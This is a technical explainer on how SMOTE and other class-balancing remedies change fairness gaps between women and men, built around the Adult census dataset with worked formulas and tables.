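# Balanced accuracy, group fairness and SMOTE: how remedies for class imbalance affect disparities between groups

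## What do balanced accuracy and group fairness measure when one class is rare?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Often the category that matters is the small one, such as loans that will default or cancerous patches in a scan. Class imbalance means that the data contain many fewer examples of that category than of the rest. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that a program trained to keep its total number of errors low may then perform poorly on the rare class and still get a good score. The best known of many remedies is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. Researchers often judge these remedies by balanced accuracy, a score that gives both classes equal weight whatever their size.

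Research on group fairness examines whether a classifier treats women and men, or Black and white people, differently. Characteristics that define the groups, such as sex and race, are called protected attributes. This research has mostly developed separately from research on class imbalance. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* that existing fairness measures do not account for how rare the class is. But a remedy for imbalance changes who receives a positive prediction, so it can also change the differences between groups. Exact definitions of both kinds of measure are needed to see how.

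### The Adult census data

The two lines of work most often share the Adult dataset, which Barry Becker extracted from 1994 US census records. Each of the 48,842 rows in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) describes one person through fourteen features, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) report in *Continuous Fair SMOTE* that high earners make up 23.93% of the file. They are both the rare class and the positive class, which is the one the classifier has to detect.

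Sex is the usual protected attribute. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women. According to *FairTest* (2015), 89% of the women and 70% of the men have low incomes, so the base rate, the share of a group that belongs to the positive class, is about 11% for women and 30% for men. Women make up a third of the file but about one in seven of its high earners. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, report that 86% of high earners are men and 14% are women, while the counts for the full file give about 85% and 15%. Published figures often differ slightly like this, partly because many researchers drop the 3,620 rows with missing values, which leaves 45,222 people and a slightly higher share of high earners.

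Two groups and two classes make four group-class cells. The Adult dataset has about 1,770 high-earning women, 9,900 high-earning men, 14,400 low-earning women and 22,700 low-earning men. Both remedies for imbalance and fairness measures depend on the smallest cell, high-earning women.

A classifier can still infer sex without the sex column, because the column on family relationships includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), call such features redundant encodings.

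The Adult dataset records only whether a person's income exceeds 50,000 dollars, which limits the conclusions it can support. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the dataset to the Current Population Survey and rebuilt it with actual incomes, so that the cut-off could be moved. In 1994, 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th among women. Moving the cut-off substantially changed the size of the fairness gaps. It also changed how much accuracy a classifier lost by closing them, and that loss was much larger near 25,000 dollars. More than three hundred fairness papers had used Adult by 2021, so much of what the field believes about how much accuracy fairness requires giving up is based on one rather extreme income cut-off.

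### Why accuracy fails and what replaces it

Every measure below comes from the confusion matrix, a table that counts the classifier's right and wrong predictions separately for each class.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Actually negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). It can mislead when one class is rare, and this problem led to SMOTE. Fernández, García and colleagues (2018), in *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data*, recount how Nitesh Chawla, as a graduate student in 2000, trained a decision tree to find possibly cancerous pixels in mammograms and reached an accuracy of about 97%. Always guessing "normal" would have given him 97.68%, because the data held 10,923 normal examples and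 260 abnormal ones (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002, *SMOTE*). The tree was also poor at finding the abnormal pixels, which was its purpose. Missing them was the more serious error, since a false negative misses a cancer while a false positive leads to further tests.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way within a group. Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on the Adult dataset and measured 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. The higher figure doesn't show that the model serves women better, because a rule that labels every woman a low earner is already right for 89% of them. The model improves on that rule by less than four points for women, compared with about nine points on the whole dataset, where labeling everyone a low earner is 76% accurate.

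The usual repair is to compute a rate within each class:

- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of actual negatives that it wrongly calls positive. The true negative rate, TNR, is 1 − FPR.
- Balanced accuracy: (TPR + TNR) / 2.
- Geometric mean: √(TPR × TNR), which Chawla and colleagues trace to Kubat and Matwin's work of 1997.

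Brodersen, Ong, Stephan and Buhmann proposed using balanced accuracy in 2010. According to the notes to MathWorks' *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* (2010), a software package for their method, the reason is that accuracy is too optimistic when a biased classifier is tested on an imbalanced dataset. The rule that always answers "normal" has an accuracy of 97.68% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, because it gets every negative right and every positive wrong. Its geometric mean is zero. In general, the geometric mean penalizes a gap between TPR and TNR more than balanced accuracy does. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 60% has a balanced accuracy of 80% and a geometric mean of 77.5%.

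Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so each example in the rare class counts for more than each example in the common one. On the mammography data, missing one abnormal pixel lowers balanced accuracy as much as 42 false alarms do, because there are 42 normal examples for each abnormal one. On Adult, missing one high earner lowers it as much as about three false alarms. These ratios follow from the class sizes alone. Anyone who optimises balanced accuracy on the mammography data therefore accepts the 42-to-1 ratio, even if they don't believe that a missed cancer is exactly 42 times as bad as a needless follow-up test.

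### Measuring the gap between groups

A hypothetical classifier illustrates the fairness measures. Its population is 100,000 people in roughly the proportions of the Adult dataset, with 67,000 men and 33,000 women. There are 24,000 high earners, and 86% of them are men.

| Group-class cell | People | Predicted high income | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 20,640 | 17,544 | TPR 85% |
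| Men, low income | 46,360 | 11,590 | FPR 25% |
| Women, high income | 3,360 | 1,512 | TPR 45% |
| Women, low income | 29,640 | 2,964 | FPR 10% |

In total, 29,134 men (43.5% of all men) and 4,476 women (13.6% of all women) receive positive predictions.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | men's share predicted positive − women's share | 43.5% − 13.6% = 29.9 points |
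| Disparate impact ratio | women's share predicted positive ÷ men's share | 13.6 ÷ 43.5 = 0.31 |
| Equal opportunity gap | men's TPR − women's TPR | 85% − 45% = 40 points |
| False positive rate gap | men's FPR − women's FPR | 25% − 10% = 15 points |
| Equalized odds | men's TPR = women's TPR, and men's FPR = women's FPR | fails, by 40 and 15 points |

Statistical parity, which some papers call demographic parity, depends only on a classifier's predictions, not on people's actual incomes. Lammers and colleagues report that the true labels in Adult already have a parity gap of 19.45 points. A classifier that made no mistakes would reproduce that gap exactly, while its equal opportunity and false positive rate gaps would both be zero, so these fairness measures can conflict. Hardt and colleagues criticized statistical parity for this, and proposed equalized odds and the weaker equal opportunity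 partly because both allow a perfect predictor. Their argument assumes that the labels are a fair record of who deserves what. If employers underpaid women in 1994, a classifier that reproduces the incomes of 1994 also reproduces that underpayment.

The disparate impact ratio divides the two shares that the parity gap subtracts, and it can give a very different impression. Shares of 2% and 1% have a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5. When positive predictions are rare, as they often are with a rare class, the gap can look small even though the ratio shows a large disparity. Some papers, including those by Lammers and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues, report one minus the ratio, so a larger number means a greater disparity. The 64.03% that Lammers and colleagues report for the Adult labels corresponds to a ratio of about 0.36.

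The ratio comes from US employment law, where the "80% rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The rule's standing is now uncertain. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review. The ratio is still useful as a statistic, but 0.8 has no special meaning outside US employment law.

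Researchers measure departures from the equalized odds condition in more than one way. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute TPR gap to the absolute FPR gap, which here gives 55 points out of a possible 200. Chakraborty and colleagues average the two signed differences, women minus men, which here gives −27.5 points. Differences with opposite signs can cancel in this average. If women had a TPR ten points below men's and an FPR ten points above, the classifier would be worse for women on both measures, but the average would be zero.

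None of these formulas takes into account whether a positive prediction is good for the person who receives it, so the same error rates can disadvantage either group, depending on how the classifier is used. If a bank uses the invented classifier to offer better accounts to high earners, women are worse off, because it misses 55% of the women who qualify and only 15% of the men. If a tax office uses it to choose people to audit for undeclared income, men are worse off, because it selects 25% of low-income men and 10% of low-income women.

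*Aequitas* (2018), the paper that introduced a toolkit for auditing bias, suggests as a rule of thumb that auditors compare false positives across groups for "punitive" uses and false negatives for "assistive" ones. The equal opportunity gap is the natural measure for an assistive use, since the false negative rate is one minus the TPR.

When a programme can help only a few people, comparing false negative rates can obscure differences between groups. *Case Study* (2020) concerns a programme that used predictions of reoffending to offer people social services, so the harm was being left out. The programme could help so few people that the false negative rate was close to 100% in every group, and the researchers preferred to compare the true positive rate (TPR). The two rates contain the same information, but a twofold difference in TPR, such as 2% against 1%, is easy to miss when it is written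 as false negative rates of 98% and 99%.

### How rarity makes some gaps unreliable

The true positive rate (TPR) for women is calculated only from women who are actually positive, and there may be only a handful of them when the positive class is rare and few of its members are women. Brzezinski and colleagues examined the consequences by listing all of the roughly 553 million possible confusion matrices for 56 people in two groups. With few positives, the equal opportunity gap can take only a few distinct values, and a gap of exactly zero becomes much more likely for reasons unrelated to fairness. Statistical parity is hardly affected because its denominators are whole groups. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all matrices as equally probable, although real classifiers don't produce them with equal probability.

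They then drew samples of 1,100 people from Adult with different shares of high earners, trained six kinds of classifier on each and repeated the split into training and test data fifty times. The equal opportunity gap again became unstable when high earners were few, because each prediction then had a large effect on the TPR. For example, if 1% of 1,100 people are high earners and half of them are women, a test set of one third contains about two such women, and a single changed prediction moves their TPR by 50 points. The full Adult file is far less extreme, but Ding and colleagues saw the same problem there when they raised the income cut-off. The confidence intervals for equal opportunity grew so wide that they could not compare methods meaningfully.

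### Balanced accuracy has no term for groups

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) lists balanced accuracy as a fairness metric, along with the statistical parity difference and the gap in true positive rates. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, but its formula does not include sex or race. Its appeal as a fairness metric is understandable because the word "balanced" suggests even treatment.

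What happens to the groups becomes visible once the overall TPR is split up. It is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the positives:

TPR = (men's share of positives × men's TPR) + (women's share of positives × women's TPR)

In the example, the overall true positive rate is 0.86 × 85% + 0.14 × 45% = 79.4%. A second classifier that found 79.4% of the high earners in each group would have the same overall rate and, if its false positive rates were unchanged, the same balanced accuracy of 80.1%. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, compared with 40 points for the first classifier. Even a classifier that missed every high-earning woman could reach 79.4% if it found 92.3% of the high-earning men.

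Balanced accuracy gives the overall TPR a weight of one half, so with these group weights, ten extra points on men's TPR raise balanced accuracy by 4.3 points, and ten extra points on women's raise it by 0.7. The false positive rate splits in the same way, weighted by each group's share of the negatives, and women make up 39% of those. Someone who tunes a model for balanced accuracy alone therefore gains about six times as much from raising the share of high-earning men it finds as from raising the share of high-earning women by the same amount, even without intending to favor men. Whether a given remedy raises men's TPR more than women's depends on where the two groups' cases lie relative to the classifier's boundary, which can't be determined from the formula.

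A classifier that always predicts the negative class has no gaps between groups, because both groups' shares of positive predictions, TPRs and FPRs are all zero. It therefore satisfies equalized odds perfectly, as Hardt and colleagues note of any constant predictor. Its disparate impact ratio is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero, which Brzezinski and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer differences to ratios. On Adult this classifier is right about 76% of the time but finds none of the high earners, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Tossing a coin for each person also gives an expected balanced accuracy of 50% and expected gaps of zero. A gap of zero therefore means little without the balanced accuracy, and a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 80.1% can still have a gap of 40 points.

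## How does SMOTE create new examples, and why does it take no account of groups?

SMOTE changes the training data and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. An analyst who wants a classifier to find more high earners in the Adult dataset runs SMOTE once on the training rows, which adds synthetic rows labelled as high earners, and then trains any classifier on the enlarged table.

The analyst could instead repeat the existing high earners, which is called random oversampling. Chawla and colleagues developed SMOTE because earlier work had found that repetition did little to help classifiers recognise the rare class. They explained this with decision trees, which classify by dividing the feature values into rectangular regions. Copies of a rare example all have the same feature values, so the tree learns a tiny region around them and misses new cases slightly outside it. Artificial examples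 between the real ones give the tree a larger region to learn. On the mammography data, trees trained on heavily repeated examples grew much bigger than trees trained with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the abnormal pixels.

### The algorithm with two features

SMOTE makes each new example in four steps.

1. Take one example of the rare class, called the seed.
2. Measure the distance from the seed to every other example of the rare class, and keep the five nearest.
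3. Pick one of those five neighbours at random.
4. Place a new example at a random position on the straight line between the seed and that neighbour, and label it as rare.

Step 4 has a simple formula, in which λ is a random number between 0 and 1:

new example = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed)

In this invented example, the seed is a woman aged 40 who works 50 hours a week, and the training data contain six other high earners. The example does not use the sex column yet.

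| High earner | Age | Weekly hours | Sex | Distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 46 | man | 5.0 |
| B | 42 | 45 | man | 5.4 |
| C | 46 | 52 | man | 6.3 |
| D | 33 | 50 | woman | 7.0 |
| E | 40 | 58 | man | 8.0 |
| F | 52 | 50 | woman | 12.0 |

SMOTE measures straight-line distance, so the distance to A is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The five nearest are A to E, and SMOTE has a one-in-five chance of picking each. If SMOTE picks C and draws λ = 0.25, the new high earner is 40 + 0.25 × 6 = 41.5 years old and works 50 + 0.25 × 2 = 50.5 hours a week.

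In this example a year of age counts as much as an hour of work. A column in dollars would outweigh both, so the units affect who is treated as a neighbour. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every feature to a range of 0 to 1.

The 2002 paper is inconsistent about λ. Its text describes one random number for the whole example, but its pseudocode draws a fresh number for each feature. With 0.25 for age and 0.9 for hours, the new person would be 41.5 years old and work 51.8 hours, which is off the line between the seed and C. Later descriptions mostly use a single λ, including those by Intharah and colleagues and by Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*

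Two fairness papers print the formula with its sign reversed. Chakraborty and colleagues give it as seed + λ × (seed − neighbour), and so does the pseudocode in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022). The reversed formula moves the new point away from the neighbour. In the example, it gives a person aged 38.5 who works 49.5 hours, on the far side of the seed, where there may be no rare examples. The programs used for these papers may not have had the same error, but anyone who implements SMOTE should use the formula in the original 2002 paper.

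The analyst also decides how many examples to add. Chawla and colleagues gave the amount as a percentage of the rare class, so 200% means two new examples for each seed, each made with one of that seed's five neighbours. They tried amounts from 50% to 500% and combined them with undersampling, which deletes examples of the common class at random. Many later users add examples until the two classes are equal. On the full Adult dataset, this requires 25,468 new high earners, slightly more than two for each real one.

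### What happens to the sex column

The algorithm above works only on numbers, but sex is a category, so how SMOTE handles it depends on how the analyst prepares the data and which version of SMOTE they use.

One option is to code women as 0 and men as 1 and treat the code as a number. A female seed, a male neighbour and λ = 0.25 then produce a synthetic person whose sex is coded as 0.25. *SMOTE-ENC* (2021) notes that such in-between values have no physical meaning. If an analyst rounds them, the new person takes the seed's sex when λ is below one half and the neighbour's otherwise.

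Another option is to leave out the categorical columns. Chawla and colleagues did this in one of their tests on the Adult dataset, keeping only the six numeric columns. The synthetic high earners therefore have an age and working hours but no sex or race.

The 2002 paper also introduced SMOTE-NC (nominal and continuous), a version for mixed data. It treats numeric features as SMOTE does and handles categories in two places.

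First, SMOTE-NC adds a fixed penalty under the square root in the distance whenever the seed and a possible neighbour differ on a category. The penalty is the square of the median standard deviation of the numeric features within the rare class. Suppose that this median is 10 in the example above. The distance to A, who is a man, becomes √(3² + 4² + 10²) = 11.2, and the distances to the other three men become 11.4, 11.8 and 12.8. The distances to the two women stay at 7.0 and 12.0. The five nearest neighbours are now D, A, B, C and F, with F replacing E.

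The second is the new example's category, which the five neighbours decide by majority vote. *Harnessing Mixed Features for Imbalance Data Oversampling* (2025) describes the two parts as separate procedures, with interpolation for the numeric features and a vote for each categorical one. Three of the five neighbours in the example are men, so SMOTE-NC records the new high earner as a man, even though the seed is a woman. It would do so even if the numeric features were interpolated between the seed and D, who are both women.

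In SMOTE-NC, a difference in sex adds the same penalty as a difference in occupation or any other categorical feature. *SMOTE-ENC* criticises this and replaces the penalty with one that reflects how strongly a category is associated with the class, but it doesn't treat protected attributes differently from other features either.

Chawla and colleagues also sketched SMOTE-N, for data that consist only of categories, though they did not test it. It measures how far apart two values of a category are by comparing the class proportions of the people who have them. For two classes, in the simplest form of the measure, the distance between "man" and "woman" is

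|men's base rate − women's base rate| + |men's share of negatives − women's share of negatives|

On the Adult dataset, this distance between women and men is 0.195 + 0.195 = 0.39, exactly twice the statistical parity gap in the labels. A larger income gap between the sexes puts women and men further apart, so female seeds tend to have more female neighbours. SMOTE-N gives a new example the most common value for each feature among the seed and its nearest neighbours, so it records more of the synthetic examples from female seeds as women. The number of new examples per seed stays the same.

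Adult, the most widely used fairness dataset, was also the one on which SMOTE-NC did poorly when Chawla and colleagues tested it in 2002. By the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives, SMOTE-NC did worse than deleting low earners at random, and SMOTE on the six numeric columns did no better than deletion. They suspected that some numeric features vary so much among high earners that points between two high earners often land among low earners, which would produce false positives.

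### Six decisions and none about groups

The 2002 pseudocode for SMOTE has three inputs: the examples of the rare class, the amount of oversampling and the number of neighbours. It has no input for specifying which column holds sex or race.

Intharah and colleagues break SMOTE down into six decisions and record how 36 later variants changed them. Their breakdown lets readers check whether each decision uses a protected attribute.

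| Decision | Choice in plain SMOTE | Role of sex or race | Variants that change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: which rare examples to start from | All, with equal weight | None | 24 |
| Amount: how many new points per seed | The same for every seed | None | 21 |
| Neighbour: which partner to use | One of the five nearest rare examples, at random | At most one more feature in the distance | 22 |
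| Placement: where the new point lands | A random position on the line | None | 13 |
| Filtering: what to remove afterwards | Nothing | None | 12 |
| Pipeline: when to run | Once, before training | None | 8 |

The class label matters in the first three rows, because seeds and neighbours must both belong to the rare class. Group membership can at most slightly influence the choice of neighbour, and only if the analyst leaves the group column in the data. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla note that SMOTE picks neighbours from the whole rare class "without regard to protected groups".

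Later variants mostly try to place new points better, some by concentrating on rare examples near the boundary with the common class and others by concentrating on sparse areas. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) concludes that SMOTE and such extensions reduce the bias against a class but "do not account for group fairness". Some variants could still change the mix of groups by accident. For example, a variant that favours seeds near the boundary will start from women more often if high-earning women tend to have features closer to those of low earners than high-earning men do, and less often if their features are further from those of low earners. Group-aware versions such as Fair-SMOTE instead take group into account when deciding how many points to add.

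SMOTE uses each real high earner as the seed for the same number of new ones, so if 15% of the seeds are women, 15% of the new points start from women. Sakho and colleagues showed mathematically that the new points also stay close to their seeds when data are plentiful. They also proved that, with the number of neighbours fixed at five, the distribution of SMOTE's examples approaches that of the real rare examples as the number of real examples grows. In the limit, SMOTE reproduces the rare class, including its mix of women and men.

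In a finite dataset, the distance between a new point and its seed depends on the number of features. Sakho and colleagues found that this distance typically shrinks like (k/n)^(1/d), where k is the number of neighbours, n the number of rare examples and d the number of features. For the 11,687 high earners in the Adult dataset, this factor is about 0.02 with two features but 0.27 with six, so with many features a new point can be fairly far from its seed. A woman whose nearest neighbours are mostly men will produce synthetic high earners whose age, hours and education lie between hers and the men's. Neither the count of women's seeds nor the arithmetic below reflects this shift towards the men's values.

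### Counting the cells

SMOTE's effect on the training data can be calculated from the counts in the four group-class cells alone. The calculation below uses published counts and assumes that every new example has the same sex as its seed. It does not forecast the predictions of a classifier trained on the data.

Dablain and colleagues give exact counts for the four combinations of class and group in the Adult dataset. Low earners outnumber high earners by 37,155 to 11,687, a factor of 3.18, so balancing the classes multiplies the number of high earners in each group by 3.18.

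| Group-class cell | Real | Synthetic | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 9,918 | 21,613 | 31,531 |
| Women, high income | 1,769 | 3,855 | 5,624 |
| Men, low income | 22,732 | 0 | 22,732 |
| Women, low income | 14,423 | 0 | 14,423 |

The odds of being a high earner are the number of high earners in a group divided by the number of low earners. For men the odds rise from 0.44 to 1.39, and for women from 0.12 to 0.39. Both have grown by the same factor of 3.18, because SMOTE has multiplied the top of each fraction and left the bottom alone. A group whose base rate was p therefore ends up with a rate of

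p′ = 3.18p / (1 − p + 3.18p)

The two groups' base rates don't grow in proportion, though, and the various ways of comparing them give different answers.

| Measure in the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men's base rate | 30.4% | 58.1% |
| Women's base rate | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| Statistical parity gap | 19.5 points | about 30 points |
| Ratio of women's rate to men's | 0.36 | 0.48 |
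| Men's odds divided by women's | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Women's share of high earners | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Women's share of all rows | 33.2% | 27.0% |

The gap has widened by more than ten points, but the ratio has moved closer to 1, which would count as an improvement under the disparate impact measure. The odds ratio hasn't changed.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that class balancing methods "completely ignore the attributes" and so make the imbalance of the protected attribute worse. That is correct for women's share of all rows, which falls by about six points because most of the added people are men, but not for women's share of high earners, which stays at 15.1%. Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, argue that balancing by class label alone is "blind to the inherent properties of the dataset" and that the share of disadvantaged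 people with the favourable label declines further after oversampling. Under uniform oversampling, that share of the data rises, with high-earning women going from 3.6% of the rows to 7.6%. The difference in numbers also grows, from about 8,100 more high-earning men than women to about 25,900 more.

Wang and colleagues go further in considering people who belong to several groups at once. They argue that some disadvantaged groups are more disadvantaged than others, and that a larger one can receive most of the new examples. When groups are defined by both sex and race, a small subgroup such as high-earning Black women gets new examples only in proportion to its size, so its share of the high earners stays as small as before.

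Randomly deleting low earners until 11,687 are left should widen the gap as much as SMOTE does. The odds in both groups again rise by a factor of 3.18, and the expected base rates are the same 58.1% and 28.1%. Weaker oversampling widens the gap less. For example, doubling the number of high earners gives rates of 46.6% and 19.7%, a gap of about 27 points.

Nor does the gap always widen. If c is the factor by which balancing multiplies the odds, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' base rates, the new gap equals the old one multiplied by

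c / [(1 + (c − 1)p₁) × (1 + (c − 1)p₂)]

For Adult this is 3.18 / (1.66 × 1.24), or about 1.5. The denominator grows with the base rates, so the gap can shrink if one group already has a high base rate. Suppose a twelfth of the population belongs to a group with a base rate of 80%, and everyone else to a group with 20%. A quarter of the population is then positive, and balancing multiplies the odds by 3. The base rates become 92.3% and 42.9%, and the gap falls from 60 points to about 49. When both groups have low base rates, as they usually do with a rare class, the gap in the training data grows. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one always rises.

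The assumption that each new example keeps the sex of its seed is the weakest part of the calculation, especially for SMOTE-NC, which assigns the most common sex among the seed's neighbours. If a high earner's sex had nothing to do with who their neighbours are, each of the five neighbours would have a 15.1% chance of being a woman, and women would be in the majority only about 2.7% of the time. SMOTE-NC would then create roughly 700 high-earning women instead of 3,855, and the gap in the training data would reach about 46 points. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because SMOTE-NC treats two people as further apart if their sex differs, and often further still if one is a "Husband" and the other a "Wife" in the family column, so women are more likely to have female neighbours. But the majority vote still favours the more common sex among the neighbours, and high earners' neighbours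 are usually men.

The same arithmetic for a second dataset, KDD Census, shows how far training data and predictions can differ. KDD Census has an income task like Adult's but is larger, with records for 299,285 people, of which only 6.2% are positive. Lammers and colleagues report a gap of 7.63 points between men and women in its labels and a value of 74.96% for one minus the disparate impact ratio. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a base rate of 10.2% for men, which leaves 2.5% for women. Balancing multiplies the odds of a positive label by 15.1, the number of negatives per positive. The base rates would become 63.2% and 28.4%, a gap of about 35 points in the training data.

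Lammers and colleagues trained a classifier with C-SMOTE, the version for data streams, and measured a gap in its predictions of 30.8 points on Adult but only 11.8 points on KDD Census. The Adult result is close to the calculated 30, but the KDD Census result suggests that the match is a coincidence. A classifier doesn't have to reproduce the proportions in its training data, because it uses each person's features. A perfect classifier would still show only the 7.63-point gap in the labels, however many synthetic examples the analyst added. The extra positives mainly affect predictions for people whose features don't clearly place them in either class, and the size of the gap depends on how many women and how many men are in that position.

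## Why can the same oversampling widen one fairness gap and narrow another?

Balancing the classes affects a classifier much as lowering its decision threshold does, the threshold being the score above which it predicts the positive class. Lowering it turns some negative predictions into positive ones in both groups. A gap widens if a larger share of men than of women lies just below the old threshold, and it narrows if a larger share of women does. Which group has the larger share can differ between people who really are high earners and people who aren't, so one gap can widen while another narrows.

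### Balancing the classes as a lower threshold

The equivalence is exact for an ideal classifier, which gives each person the true probability of being positive, given that person's features and the class proportions in the training data. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors when it is written as odds, the probability of being positive divided by the probability of being negative:

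odds of being positive = (frequency of these features among positives ÷ their frequency among negatives) × (number of positives ÷ number of negatives)

Suppose an analyst repeats the high earners in the Adult dataset until the classes are equal. The first factor stays the same, because copying high earners doesn't change what they are like. The second becomes 3.18 times as large, as calculated earlier, so balancing multiplies everyone's odds by 3.18, which adds 1.16 to their log-odds.

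| Probability with the original data | Odds | Odds × 3.18 | Probability after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 23.9% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.36 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.18 | 76% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 28.6 | 97% |

With the usual 50% threshold, the balanced classifier labels as high earners exactly the people to whom the original classifier gave a probability of at least 23.9%, which is the share of high earners in the data. In any dataset, full balancing has the same effect as moving the original classifier's threshold from 50% to the share of positives. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also notes that, with two classes, adjusting log-odds is equivalent to moving the threshold.

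The factor is the same for both groups, so a woman and a man with the same original probability still have the same probability afterwards. The ranking stays the same, and nobody loses a positive prediction. Predictions change only for people with original probabilities between 23.9% and 50%, and the share of people in that band can differ greatly between the two groups. The band may also contain few people. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that correcting for changed class proportions may have little effect when the classes are well separated.

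### How closely real classifiers follow the rule

Real classifiers only estimate probabilities. SMOTE also breaks the derivation's assumption that the first factor in the formula stays fixed, because its interpolated examples change the distribution of features in the class. Intharah and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that SMOTE's points do not in general follow the distribution of the real rare class and become very sparse near its outer edge.

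In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets, once on the original data and once after each of three ways of making the classes equal in size. For each model they report a calibration intercept, which is zero when the predicted log-odds are right on average and negative when the model overestimates risk. We can use these intercepts to check whether balancing simply adds a constant to the log-odds. If so, the intercept should fall to minus that constant, which depends only on the share of positives.

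| Task and model | Positives | Expected intercept | Random deletion | Random repetition | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

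Logistic regression follows the rule almost exactly, even with SMOTE. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, follow it when the analyst deletes negatives, but SMOTE shifts their predictions by only about half the expected amount on one task and about a tenth on the other. This is probably because trees can isolate copies or synthetic points in their own regions, which leaves predictions for new patients closer to what they were before balancing. Two other models in the study had intercepts below −2.5 before any balancing, so they are unusable for this comparison.

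Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried to undo the shift by subtracting the constant from the log-odds of boosted trees after SMOTE. On Adult, this more than doubled the error in the predicted probabilities, from 0.035 to 0.082, as would be expected if SMOTE had shifted the log-odds by much less than the 1.16 subtracted. Liu hypothesizes instead that SMOTE distorts the features of the rare class.

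Older work disagrees about how much changing the class proportions affects decision trees. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the share of negatives so that a standard learner makes the best decisions for given costs of error, but argues that such changes have little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) finds that the probability estimates in a tree's leaves normally become biased when the training proportions differ from the real ones. The table suggests that either can happen, depending on the learner and on how the analyst balances the data.

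The threshold shift is therefore a good description of logistic regression and a rougher one of SMOTE with boosted trees.

### An example with normally distributed scores

The effect on the gaps is easiest to see in an invented population where every rate can be calculated. Two thirds of the people are men. The base rate is 30% for men and 11% for women, as in the Adult dataset. A classifier gives everyone a score, and the scores for each combination of group and class follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

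The share of a cell above a threshold is Φ(mean − threshold), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Group-class cell | Mean score | Share above 1.0 | Share above 0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive (TPR) | 1.0 | Φ(0) = 50.0% | Φ(1.0) = 84.1% | 34.1 points |
| Women, positive (TPR) | 0.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% | 38.3 points |
| Men, negative (FPR) | −0.5 | Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% | Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% | 24.2 points |
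| Women, negative (FPR) | −1.0 | Φ(−2.0) = 2.3% | Φ(−1.0) = 15.9% | 13.6 points |

Men make up 84.5% of the positives and 61.1% of the negatives, and these shares determine the weights for the overall rates. All figures come from unrounded values, so recalculating them from the rounded ones can give a slightly different last digit.

| Measure | Calculation | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
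| Overall TPR | 0.845 × men's TPR + 0.155 × women's TPR | 47.0% | 81.8% |
| Overall FPR | 0.611 × men's FPR + 0.389 × women's FPR | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| Men predicted positive | 0.30 × TPR + 0.70 × FPR | 19.7% | 46.8% |
| Women predicted positive | 0.11 × TPR + 0.89 × FPR | 5.4% | 21.7% |
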